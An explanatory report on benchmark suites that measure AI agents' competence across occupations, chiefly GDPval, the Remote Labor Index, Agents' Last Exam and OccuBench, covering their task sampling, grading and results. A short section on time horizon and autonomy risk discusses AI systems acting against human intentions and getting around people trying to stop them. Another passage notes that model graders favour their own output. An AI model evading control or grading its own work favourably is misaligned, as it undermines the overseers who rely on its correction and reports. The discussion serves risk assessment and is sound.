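# Measuring the breadth of AI agents' competence with task suites that span occupations

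## What occupation-spanning task suites are for

An occupation-spanning suite is a set of test tasks from the work of many professions, with one common procedure for scoring an AI system's work on them. In one task from *GDPval*, a suite that OpenAI released in September 2025, the system plays a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. The concierge team handles reservations for a secondary membership that lets people live on the property while they buy or build a home there. The system gets one Word document with the steps for these reservations and another with screenshots, and has to write the team's standard operating procedure as a PDF with screenshots and professional branding that works on paper and on screen. A professional has also made a PDF for the same task, and other experts in the occupation say which of the two they prefer without knowing which came from a machine.

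Occupation-spanning suites pool hundreds of tasks because the combined score may indicate how much paid work an AI system could do acceptably, and in how many occupations. Very few people care about the result on a single task, such as writing up golf-club reservations. A direct test of capability can also give an earlier signal than adoption rates and growth figures, which lag behind the technology. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) point out in *GDPval* that electricity and computers took years or even decades to spread through the economy.

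Some suites have a different purpose. In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) note that AI systems have mastered games, olympiad mathematics and competitive programming, yet core industries have changed much less than those results might suggest. They attribute a good part of this gap to benchmarks. Developers improve what benchmarks measure, and few benchmarks measured long professional workflows, so Sun and colleagues also see a suite as a target for developers. *JobBench* (2026) objects to choosing tasks by economic value at all, because this tells "a replacement story". It takes its tasks from duties that workers say they would like to hand over.

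How far any of these readings holds depends on what the graders assess. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, examined another GDPval task, in which the system writes a risk-assessment tool for reviewing applicants for federal grants. In a real grants office, somebody would then have to sign off the tool and archive it, but the graders assess only the document. A high score on tasks like this one is evidence about the quality of documents, and Hua and colleagues warn against treating it as evidence of competence across the whole grant review process.

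### Agents, tasks and occupations

An agent is an AI system that takes actions as well as answering questions. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, count a test as agentic if the system alternates between observing and acting in an interactive environment, such as a web browser or a desktop. Sun and colleagues add that an agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that assembles the model's prompts, runs its tools and compresses its record of a long session. A score therefore applies to a particular combination of model and harness. The strongest entry in Sun and colleagues' June 2026 results was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness.

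"Task" has two meanings in this field. Labour economists use it for a line in a job description, such as "prepare adjusting journal entries" for an accountant. People who build task suites use it for one specific case of such work, with its own files and its own standard for a good result. A single line in a job description could produce thousands of test tasks.

The job descriptions come mostly from the O*NET database, which the US Department of Labor sponsors and nearly every suite uses somewhere in its design. O*NET groups occupations into 23 job families, which O*NET OnLine's *Browse by Job Family* defines as groups of occupations with similar work and similar requirements in skill, education and credentials. The taxonomy has 1,016 occupational titles, of which 923 are designated for data collection. The rest are military jobs and catch-all categories. By August 2026, O*NET had data from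 job-holders and occupational experts for 912 occupations, according to its *What's New?* (2026). Each occupation has its own list of task statements. Version 31.0 of the database contains 18,838 of them, most rated for importance, relevance and frequency.

Work activities cut across this hierarchy because the same activity can apply to many jobs. They are listed at three levels of detail: 41 general activities (such as getting information), 332 intermediate ones and 2,087 detailed ones. The same activity can look quite different from one job to the next. The database links the detailed activity "Execute sales or other financial transactions" both to casino cashiers, who cash cheques for patrons, and to online merchants, who e-mail confirmations of completed orders. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) uses this pair to show that judging work by its activities alone is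 imprecise, since one job happens largely in person and the other entirely at a computer. A suite that includes an activity in one occupation has therefore not necessarily tested it as it occurs in another.

Test makers take the size of each occupation from US wage and employment statistics. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives employment and pay in about 830 occupations as of May 2025, covering 155.5 million jobs with a mean annual wage of $69,770. Employment multiplied by mean pay gives an occupation's wage bill, a common measure of its economic weight. The 3.4 million registered nurses earn an average of $101,420, for a wage bill of roughly $345 billion. Fast food and counter workers are more numerous, at 3.9 million, but they average $32,150, for a wage bill of about $125 billion. These statistics and the O*NET taxonomy build on the same federal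 classification of occupations, so test makers can attach a headcount or a sum of money to a test task. The statistics leave out the self-employed, household workers and most of agriculture, so they miss much of the freelance work from which some tests take their tasks.

### From ratings on paper to tests of work

Before anyone tested AI systems across occupations, economists estimated what the systems could do by reading job descriptions, in what are called exposure studies. In the one that later suites cite most readily, Eloundou and colleagues asked whether access to a language model would at least halve the time a person needs for each work activity or task, with no loss of quality. Raters could answer no, yes with the model alone, or yes but only with further software built on top of it. People who knew OpenAI's models well rated the detailed activities and some of the tasks, while GPT-4,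 then a new model, rated every task.

By this measure, a language model alone would greatly speed up about 15 percent of US work tasks, and adding software would raise the share to between 47 and 56 percent. Eloundou and colleagues also estimated that, with software-dependent tasks counted at half weight, about 80 percent of the workforce were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent were in occupations with more than half exposed.

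Exposure in this sense means that a person could work faster with help, not that the system could do the task alone. Eloundou and colleagues did not distinguish between helping workers and displacing them. The ratings were also less reliable than the headline percentages suggest. GPT-4 and the human raters agreed 81 percent of the time on whether the model would suffice without added software, but the correlation between their ratings was only 0.22. High agreement is easy to reach when most answers are no. Two raters who each said yes to a random 15 percent of tasks would agree about three quarters of the time. The correlation was higher, at 0.65, on the looser measure that included added software. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that the human raters came from a narrow range of occupations, and the raters were often judging work they had never done.

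The more basic problem is that exposure studies don't have a model do any of the work. Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025), in *Self-Building Benchmarks*, call the conclusions of these studies speculative because they lack evidence on performance. Their own attempt to gather that evidence shows how much harder it is to test models than to rate tasks. They had a language model write practical exams for O*NET tasks in business and finance, management, and computing. Of the 2,058 core tasks in those fields, only 149 suited an exam that a model could take using text alone, without other tools.

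Computer scientists had been testing AI systems in one field or one simulated workplace at a time. WorkBench (2024) used a mock office, where the best model at the time completed 43 percent of the tasks. TheAgentCompany (2024) simulated a software firm, where the strongest agent finished 30 percent of the work unaided. SWE-Lancer (2025) used real freelance programming jobs and their real prices. These tests gave hard evidence of performance, but del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler note that the tests did not follow any official taxonomy of tasks, so it was difficult to say what share of an occupation they represented. The tests also clustered heavily around programming. Wang and colleagues mapped 43 agent benchmarks onto the US labour market and found them concentrated in computer and mathematical work, which employs 7.6 percent of US workers.

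The suites published from 2025 onwards combine the economists' map of occupations with the computer scientists' insistence on finished work. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) presents GDPval, which covers 44 occupations, as the next step after exam questions and single-field tests. *JobBench* (2026) has 130 tasks in 35 occupations, and *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) has more than a thousand tasks in 55 subfields of mainly digital work.

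### Three meanings of breadth

People call both tests and systems broad, but they sometimes mean different things. Breadth of testing is the number of fields a suite's tasks cover, or the share of a taxonomy they cover. It depends only on the suite, not on how systems perform. Breadth of success is the number of fields in which a given system meets the success standard, the rule for deciding whether an output is good enough. Evenness is how little a system's performance varies across fields.

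A suite can cover many fields, and agents can perform evenly across them, while passing very few tasks. *Agents' Last Exam* has tasks in all 55 of its subfields, but in June 2026 the agents that Sun and colleagues tested fully passed, on average, fewer than 1 percent of the tasks in its hardest tier. Performance on that tier was also very even, but only because nearly all the agents failed nearly everywhere.

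A single average cannot show which of two systems is broader. Suppose two systems take tests in ten occupations and both average 50 percent. The first scores 50 in every occupation, while the second scores 90 in five and 10 in the other five. With a pass mark of 60, the first system passes in no occupation and the second in five. With a pass mark of 40, the first passes in all ten and the second still passes in five. Which system is broader therefore depends on the chosen pass mark.

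Performance varies enough between occupations for this to matter. Patwardhan and colleagues found some occupations in which every model they tested in 2025 did badly against human experts, and others in which several models nearly matched them. Performance probably also varies within each occupation. Eloundou and colleagues report from earlier research that exposure to AI tends to vary across an occupation's tasks, so a passing average for lawyers could hide some part of a lawyer's work that the system cannot do at all.

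### Finished files and live environments

The golf-club task consists of one request and one file in return. Everything the system needs is in the prompt or the attachments, and the task ends when it submits the PDF. GDPval tasks generally work this way. OpenAI notes in its announcement that the suite misses cases where a model would have to build up context or improve its work over several drafts, as a lawyer does after hearing back from a client. The difference from agent tests is easy to overstate, because the OpenAI models in GDPval could search the web and run code, and so might take many steps to produce a file. But nothing in the setting responds to what the model does, since there is no client to question and no shared system that a mistake could change.

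Other suites do put the system in a live environment. In *Agents' Last Exam* the agent gets a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer, with professional software installed. It reads the screen, moves the mouse, types commands and edits files, seeing the result of each action, until it decides that it has finished. A program then compares its output with reference material that the agent could not see. Sun and colleagues accept only whole workflows, so applying a colour filter to a video is too small a task. Moving a running cheetah from one video into footage of a race qualifies because the agent has to track the animal, cut it out frame by frame, composite it and match the colours, and an early error spoils the later steps. AutomationBench, one of seven professional suites compared in *ShellBench* (2026), is closer to ordinary office conditions. Its 600 workflows run across 47 simulated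 business applications and include misleading records, and the agent is graded on the state in which it leaves those applications.

Running a task in a live environment does not guarantee that its tests are thorough. Hua and colleagues examined a task from the software engineering benchmark APEX-SWE that asks for a script to upload a file of user records to a storage service. They wrote one script that uploaded only the first row and another that scrambled all the e-mail addresses. Both passed all six of the task's tests. They found that in 13 of the 25 public tasks of this type, a deliverable could alter established content from the source data and still pass.

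The distinction between files and live environments may not matter much to an employer, since a person can read a file before anyone acts on it. It matters more when the worry is a system acting unchecked. Such a system would have to find its own context and notice its own errors, and a score for single deliverables is weak evidence of either ability. Patwardhan and colleagues did test GPT-5 on GDPval with shorter, vaguer prompts, and it performed worse.

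### Length of task and the risk of autonomous action

Breadth is how many kinds of work a system can do. Other tests measure how long a task it can manage. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which a statistical model of its results predicts a given chance of success, usually 50 percent. A system with a 50 percent time horizon of four hours should complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, with a higher share of shorter tasks and a lower share of longer ones. The system itself may take minutes or all night to do a four-hour task.

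Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. An autonomy risk assessment is a judgement of whether a system could cause serious harm by acting on its own, and it can be made before the system goes into use or while it is running. Breadth and time horizon both look like evidence for such a judgement, because a system that can do only one kind of work, or only ten-minute jobs, would presumably have fewer ways to get around the people trying to stop it.

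A table of occupational scores does not by itself support a judgement of that sort. Somebody has to decide how much each occupation counts, and a suite that weights by the wage bill may rank two systems differently from one that weights all fields equally. It is also not obvious that economic breadth tracks risk. Employers pay registered nurses some $345 billion a year, but it is hard to see how skill at nursing would help a system escape human control, whereas some poorly paid or rare skill might help a great deal. Even if assessors knew which kinds of breadth mattered, breadth and time horizon come from different tests with different success standards, so an assessor who wants to use both would still need a defensible way to combine them.

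## How GDPval samples work by wages

A suite's sampling frame is the list of occupations, tasks or projects from which it draws its sample. To build GDPval's frame, Patwardhan and colleagues took every sector that contributed more than 5 percent of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. The nine sectors that qualified made up about three quarters of GDP. From each sector they then chose the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages, except in retail, which supplied only four, so the total is 44. They do not explain why retail has only four, but the sector had probably run out of occupations that passed the digital filter, since its fourth, private detectives and investigators, has total wages of only $2.4 billion.

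| Sector | Share of US GDP | Largest wage bill in the sample | Smallest wage bill in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real estate, rental and leasing | 13.8% | Property managers, $24.5 billion | Concierges, $1.8 billion |
| Government | 11.3% | Compliance officers, $33.8 billion | Recreation workers, $11.5 billion |
| Manufacturing | 10.0% | Production supervisors, $51.1 billion | Mechanical engineers, $31.6 billion |
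| Professional, scientific and technical services | 8.1% | Software developers, $239.2 billion | Project management specialists, $108.8 billion |
| Health care and social assistance | 7.6% | Registered nurses, $323.1 billion | Medical secretaries, $37.9 billion |
| Finance and insurance | 7.4% | Financial managers, $147.7 billion | Financial and investment analysts, $39.7 billion |
| Retail trade | 6.3% | General and operations managers, $477.2 billion | Private detectives, $2.4 billion |
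| Wholesale trade | 5.8% | Sales representatives (non-technical), $103.2 billion | Order clerks, $3.9 billion |
| Information | 5.4% | Producers and directors, $16.6 billion | Film and video editors, $2.4 billion |

GDPval ranks occupations by total wages only within each sector. Concierges were included with total wages of $1.8 billion, while an occupation in professional services with $100 billion would have been left out. Real estate is the largest sector by GDP, but much of its contribution is rent, and its five occupations together earn about $62 billion a year, compared with about $741 billion for the five in professional services.

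The sectors are also a little arbitrary. Patwardhan and colleagues put each occupation in the sector that employs the most people in it, so general managers count as retail and customer service representatives as finance. Education, construction, transport and restaurants fall below the 5 percent threshold or outside the list, so GDPval has no schoolteachers. GDPval also leaves out the catch-all categories in the federal statistics. One of these, "Computer Occupations, All Other", includes penetration testers, who break into computer systems to find weaknesses.

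GDPval uses wages to select occupations, but not to decide how many tasks each one gets. Each of the 44 occupations has 30 tasks, for a total of 1,320. Five tasks from each occupation are in a public "gold subset" of 220. The combined wages of general and operations managers are about 265 times those of concierges, but both occupations have the same number of tasks.

### The digital filter

To find the mostly digital occupations, Patwardhan and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, label each O*NET task as "primarily manual/physical" or "primarily digital/knowledge work". An occupation passed if digital tasks made up at least 60 percent of its work. Tasks did not all count equally. O*NET rates how often workers do a task (up to 7), how important it is (up to 5) and how relevant it is to the job (up to 100). Dividing each rating by its maximum and averaging the three gives a score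 *a* for each task. The occupation's digital score is then:

digital score = (sum of *a* over the digital tasks) ÷ (sum of *a* over all tasks)

Counter and rental clerks are a close case. GPT-4o labelled ten of their 16 tasks as digital, and their score is 63.9 percent. Counting all tasks equally would give 62.5 percent, so the O*NET ratings barely matter here. The result depends much more on the labels. GPT-4o labelled advising customers on the use and care of merchandise as digital, but greeting customers and discussing what they want to rent as manual. If it had labelled any one of the ten digital tasks as manual, the score would have fallen below 60 percent and the occupation would have been excluded. Recreation workers, at 62.5 percent, are about as close to the threshold. The other 42 occupations all score above 70 percent.

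The filter's "digital" label covers knowledge work of any kind, whether or not it happens on a computer, which is why registered nurses score 81 percent. Patwardhan and colleagues checked the scores against an older framework by the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor. They found that occupations with high digital scores involve more non-routine thinking and less manual work, which supports reading the filter as a rough test for knowledge work.

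### Who wrote and reviewed the tasks

People who had worked in each occupation wrote its tasks, based on their own work. They needed at least four years of experience and had 14 on average. OpenAI accepted about one in ten applicants after interviews, background checks, training and a quiz. It paid the experts at least $40 an hour, and most of them lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. Each task's writer also produced the human deliverable for it.

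OpenAI's models checked whether each draft task was relevant to the occupation, hard enough, and done mainly on a computer. A human generalist then reviewed it, followed by someone from the same occupation and a final reviewer who worked with the writer until the task met the standard. Each task had at least three human reviews and five on average. Most reviewers came from the same pool as the writers, so they may have shared the writers' ideas of what a good task looks like.

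Task writers estimated how long each public task would take a professional, and reviewers checked the estimates. Half of the tasks take five hours or less, and the longest takes 100 hours. The average is less certain, because *GDPval* gives 404 minutes (about 6.7 hours) in one place and about 9.5 hours in another.

### What the filters remove

GDPval can include a sector or an occupation but leave out much of its work. Patwardhan and colleagues exclude manual work, as well as tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. The remaining tasks are mostly paperwork. In one police task, described in Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, the system plays a firearms training coordinator and writes a report for the chief of police on buying new rifles, but the test doesn't cover the training itself.

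The review process removes tacit knowledge that a task writer might have left in. A reviewer from the occupation had to confirm that someone else in it could complete the task with the material provided. This rule is sensible for a fair test, but it excludes work that depends on knowing a particular client or remembering why the firm stopped using a supplier, and people who have been in a job for ten years do a lot of this work.

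In the golf-club task from the previous section, for example, the system writes instructions for the club's proprietary reservation software without opening it. An employee writing the same document could click through a booking and notice that a step no longer works.

GDPval similarly leaves out live conversation. Customer service representatives have a digital score of 100 percent, and a GDPval task can include the record of a support conversation as a file, but no customer replies during the task.

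The largest part of the work that GDPval's tasks leave out may be finding out what the task is. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces an example in which the system is the audio technician for a touring band and has to draw a one-page plan of the stage. According to the request, the drummer sings and wants a monitor at about the ten o'clock position with both vocalists in it, the guitarist does not sing, and the bass player wants a microphone for occasional banter. A real technician would have to get all this from five musicians, some of whom might contradict each other, and doing so is a good part of the job.

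Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much this help matters by shortening the prompts to 42 percent of their original length on average. The short prompts left out where to find data in the attached files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse with them, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. They report the size of the drop only in a chart, and they used an earlier version of the public tasks, so the results are not directly comparable with the main scores. GPT-5 still received the right files and instructions on what to produce, so a larger drop seems likely in an office where nobody has yet decided what document to write.

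### Blind grading and how far graders agree

On the public tasks, experts took more than an hour on average to make each blind comparison between a model's deliverable and the professional's. Every model attempted every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, which gives 1,980 judgements per model. The win-or-tie rate is the share of these judgements in which the grader rated the model's work as good as or better than the professional's.

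The blinding was imperfect. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. An expert with a view about AI could have acted on these clues.

To measure how far graders agree, Patwardhan and colleagues score each judgement as 1 if the grader preferred the model, 0 if the grader preferred the human and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two judgements *H*₁ and *H*₂ of the same deliverable is then:

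agreement = 1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|

If one expert records a tie and the other a win, they count as half in agreement. On average, two experts agreed 71 percent of the time, whereas two graders who tossed coins would agree 50 percent of the time. Some of the disagreement averages out over 1,980 judgements, but any single verdict is weak evidence about which deliverable was better.

OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5, which compares two deliverables using a scoring guide written by experts. It agreed with the experts 66 percent of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues describe this as only 5 points below the agreement between experts, but chance agreement is 50 percent, so the grader's margin over chance is about three quarters of the experts' margin. It agreed with people less when it judged the stronger OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that models favour their own output.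 It could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, in some cases because it had no internet access. OpenAI released it as an experimental tool and still recommends human graders.

### The first results

In September 2025 the best of seven models was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, with a win-or-tie rate of 47.6 percent. The first version of *GDPval* mistakenly described this as matching or beating the experts in "just over half the tasks". The later version corrects the phrase to "just under half", the wording OpenAI had used in its announcement. OpenAI's models had improved quickly, from a win rate of 12.5 percent for GPT-4o, released in spring 2024, to 39.0 percent for GPT-5, released in summer 2025.

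The strongest models came close to parity with professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade. In software development, graders usually preferred both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to the professionals, as Transformer noted. Win rates were highest on tasks of up to two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer.

Some of the models' success may have come from presentation. Claude did best on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, while GPT-5 did best on plain text, where all the models did poorly. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) suggests that neat layouts swayed the graders even where the content was no better. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the plain-text tasks come from different occupations, so comparing formats cannot show whether presentation made the difference.

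A prompting experiment in the GDPval paper gives the suspicion some support. GPT-5 had been losing points to obvious formatting faults, including black squares in more than half of its PDFs. The researchers gave it a general prompt to convert its files into images and inspect them before submitting. GPT-5 then inspected its work in 97 percent of runs, up from 15 percent. The black squares disappeared, and the share of slide files with serious formatting errors fell from 86 to 64 percent. Its win rate rose by 5 percentage points, but the prompt may not account for the whole gain, because the researchers also let the system fetch web pages and had a second copy of GPT-5 pick the best of four attempts. Raising reasoning effort from low to high had a similar effect, adding as much as 4.3 points for o3, an earlier OpenAI model, and as much as 6.1 points for GPT-5.

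These gains are large enough to change a ranking, and none of them required a new model. A GDPval score therefore depends on the prompt, the tools and the effort setting as well as the model. OpenAI also trained an experimental version of GPT-5 specifically to do better on GDPval, which improved its performance.

### What a win rate of 50 percent means

A model with a win-or-tie rate of 50 percent is slightly worse than a professional, because the rate counts every tie as a success for the model. Suppose two equally good professionals did the same tasks and graders called a tie 20 percent of the time. Each would win 40 percent of the comparisons and have a win-or-tie rate of 60 percent. Parity is therefore 50 percent plus half the share of ties. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports the win rate and the win-or-tie rate separately, so readers can see the difference.

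The model's deliverable is compared with one professional's, so the model can lose with usable work or win because the professional's work was poor. A 50 percent rate therefore doesn't mean that the model succeeds on half the tasks and fails on the other half. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review GPT-5's losses. The experts rated nearly half as acceptable but weaker than the human version. They rated about 29 percent as bad or worse, including roughly 3 percent that would have been catastrophic in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In another 23 percent, they thought GPT-5's version was better.

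For an employer, the value of a given win rate depends on how long it takes to check the work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate this for a professional who tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task if the result is not good enough:

expected time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

Here *M* is the model's time, *R* the time to review its work, *w* its win rate and *H* the time to do the task by hand. On the public tasks, *H* averaged 404 minutes and *R* 109 minutes. GPT-5 needed about 5 minutes and had a win rate of 39 percent, so the expected time is 5 + 109 + 246 = 360 minutes. GPT-5 was 90 times faster than a person at producing a file, but using it would have made the person only about 12 percent faster. Using GPT-4o would have made the person slower.

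By the same formula, a model as fast as GPT-5 with a win rate of 50 percent would make the professional about 28 percent faster. One that always won would make the professional only about three and a half times as fast, because the review would still take nearly two hours. The formula can understate the model's benefit because it assumes that the professional starts from scratch after every loss. It can also overstate the benefit because it ignores the harm from catastrophic mistakes that the reviewer misses.

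### What happens once models pass the professionals

Models passed the 50 percent line within months. A 2026 conference poster for *GDPval* reports that the best model won or tied against industry experts about 74 percent of the time. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reported 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5, 80.3 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI does not say whether people or a model graded the work, which matters because its automated grader was least reliable on strong OpenAI models and GPT-5.5 leads Claude Opus 4.7 by less than 5 points.

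Scores this high may also be near the maximum the method can produce. If two graders agree 71 percent of the time, and each is equally likely to err on any task, then each picks the worse deliverable about 18 percent of the time. A model that was better on every task would then win only about 82 percent of comparisons. The real maximum is probably higher, since graders should agree more when one deliverable is clearly better. But some of the remaining losses must be grading noise, and the win rate cannot show whether a model is slightly better than professionals or far better.

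Patwardhan and colleagues anticipated the problem and argue that GDPval has no upper limit, because work by stronger models can replace the human deliverables as the basis for comparison. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has done roughly this with its automated version, GDPval-AA. AI systems attempt the 220 public tasks with a command line and a web browser, and AI judges compare one system's work with another's. The company converts the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison. The first version used one judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. In June 2026 a panel of three models replaced it, and Artificial Analysis set the scale so that the professionals' deliverables scored about 1000, according to systems-analysis.ru's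 *GDPval-AA v2*.

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 a rating of 1,853 on that scale. Taken literally, this means the judges would prefer its work to a professional's more than 99 percent of the time. That is a strong conclusion to draw from AI judges and a chain of comparisons mostly between models, and no panel of human experts has reported a rate close to 99 percent.

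The ratings also can't be compared across versions. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5* (2026) put that model at 1932 in June, before the scale changed, and by September its rating on the new scale was about 1723. Version 2.1 has a different anchor, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, fixed at 1600. Because the anchor is a model, the ratings show how systems compare with each other but no longer how they compare with a person. In late November 2026 Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first, at 1866, but the next two models were within 10 points of it and the margins of error were about 26 points.

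A higher rating may not mean a more capable system. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points lower on GDPval-AA than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but about 90 points higher on a test built from projects that last several weeks. GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per GDPval task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. One plausible explanation is that it stopped polishing its work sooner, which would hurt its results more when finished files are compared against each other than in a long project.

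Developers and testers have since moved on to other suites. GDPval-AA was part of Artificial Analysis' main index in April 2026, but the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* for version 5 lists it only among the additional tests. The launch tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* omit GDPval but include AutomationBench, which uses simulated business applications. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4 percent on it.

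## Suites that sample work in other ways, and their standards of success

GDPval starts from national accounts and wages, and professionals then wrote its tasks. Other suites start from projects that clients had paid for, work that runs on professional software, duties that workers would like to hand over, or one organisation's own jobs. The suites also define success differently. The best published scores on them range from 19 to 80 percent, and much of that spread comes from differences between the tests rather than between the systems.

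### Projects that clients had already paid for

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) took most of its 240 projects from the freelance market. In one project, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a client wants an engagement ring redrawn with a marquise-cut stone instead of an emerald-cut one. The system gets a photo and a table of specifications, and has to deliver a 3D model and photorealistic pictures of the ring in rose and yellow gold. In another project, it gets only a recorded voiceover and has to produce a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

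The sampling frame is the list of job categories on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Mazeika and colleagues considered O\*NET but found that it suited long-term occupations better than one-off jobs. They started with Upwork's 64 categories and removed those whose work needs physical labour (such as local photography), takes time to show results (such as improving a site's search ranking) or is hard to display in a web browser (such as back-end programming). They then posted a job advertisement for each of the 43 remaining categories and bought samples of past work from freelancers, at an average price of $41. After several rounds of review, the projects covered 23 categories.

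The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects ran past 100 hours or $10,000. Completion times match those of a random sample of Upwork jobs, which is some evidence that the projects are typical. But freelancers chose which of their old jobs to sell and may have chosen ones they were proud of.

The professional who did the work supplies the brief and the input files, so the AI system has everything it needs but cannot ask questions. Mazeika and colleagues also left out projects that require dealing with people. According to Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*, even high scores on such self-contained tasks would not mean that AI could take over digital professions from end to end. People in those professions would do less by hand and delegate more to AI, as programmers already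 do.

Evaluators grade each project by reviewing the brief, the input files, and the deliverables from both the system and the professional. The system's work scores 1 if a reasonable client would not accept it because it meets the brief less well than the professional's or is much lower in quality. It scores 2 if it meets the brief as well as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it, and 3 if it is also better overall. The automation rate is the share of projects that score 2 or 3. Mazeika and colleagues had tried a detailed checklist for each project, but found that work could satisfy it and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

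The paper reports that evaluators agreed more than 94 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for GDPval's experts. The higher rate could be due to chance, because nearly every project failed in the first round of tests. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5 percent of projects would agree about 95 percent of the time. An agreement rate from a later round, with more passes, would be more informative.

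The suite also has measures in money. One of them, "autoflation", is the percentage by which AI would lower the cost of the whole set of projects if each went to the cheapest worker, human or machine, that could complete it:

autoflation = 1 − (sum of the lowest successful costs) ÷ (sum of the human costs)

Suppose people charged $200 for one project and $800 for another, and an AI system completes the first for $20 but fails the second. The automation rate is 50 percent, but the total cost falls only from $1,000 to $820, so autoflation is 18 percent.

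In October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5 percent. By mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety had measured 6.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

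Better setups explain some of this rise. Epoch AI thinks the first tests probably understated what the models could do. For its 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised the work, and the first revised it until the critic was satisfied or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Claude Fable 5, which costs more to run. But the models must account for much of the rise, since Claude Fable 5.2 has about twice the rate of the other two models in Anthropic's own comparison.

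### Work that a computer can check

Sun and colleagues based *Agents' Last Exam* on the federal taxonomy of occupations instead of ranking industries by economic weight. They grouped occupations that use similar software for similar work and dropped sectors whose core work is not digital, which left 55 subfields in 13 clusters. Professionals then supplied projects they had already finished, many of which had taken them days or weeks. The pool had 1,490 tasks, including 323 that still awaited a final quality check.

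Sun and colleagues include a task only if its output can be checked against something definite, and this shapes the sample. Their example of an unsuitable task is "Design an RPG game with monsters", because there is no correct game to compare the result with. A task that asks for a copy of an existing game is suitable, because a program can compare the maps, characters and events with the original. Copying a game may be as much work as designing one, but it calls for accuracy more than taste. The Remote Labor Index can include more open-ended design because people judge the results.

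The grading program scores each output from 0 to 1, but the headline results count only full passes. An output with a missing file or one wrong part fails, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) explains.

The results are easy to misquote because some cover all the tasks and others only the hardest tier. GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness completed 26.2 percent of all tasks, 8.6 percent of those in the hardest tier, and under 50 percent of those in the easiest. Sun and colleagues report an average across agents of under 1 percent on the hardest tier, while PYMNTS reports 2.6 percent, perhaps because its average includes a different set of agents. Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness failed every task in the hardest tier. Spending more did not reliably help, since one setup used $630 of computing and succeeded only 2.9 percent of the time.

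Some work runs on systems that test makers can't access. A hospital is unlikely to lend out its triage system, and nobody would let an experimental agent respond to alerts at a real nuclear reactor. *OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to simulate the workplace. The simulator receives rules, a starting state and a list of tools the agent can use. When the agent books a hotel room, for example, the simulator generates the reply and has to keep track of how many rooms are left.

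OccuBench has 382 tasks in 100 scenarios, including emergency triage, train dispatch and irrigation control. A task takes about 16 tool calls on average. Language models produced the tasks, the reference solutions and the rubrics, which list what a good result must include. An automated verifier passes or fails the agent based on the record of its actions. In April 2026, GPT-5.2 passed the most tasks, with 79.6 percent, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with 72.3 percent.

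These scores partly depend on the simulator. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 was the best agent but the worst simulator. Even with a capable simulator, only 85.7 percent of pairs of agents kept the same order. The simulator also can't test an agent on aspects of the job that its underlying model hasn't learned. For example, real triage nurses meet patients who leave out the symptom that matters, and a language model may not simulate such a patient.

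Scores for single industries are even less certain. The published percentages for health care are consistent with a total of 21 tasks, so succeeding at one more or one fewer changes the score by almost 5 points.

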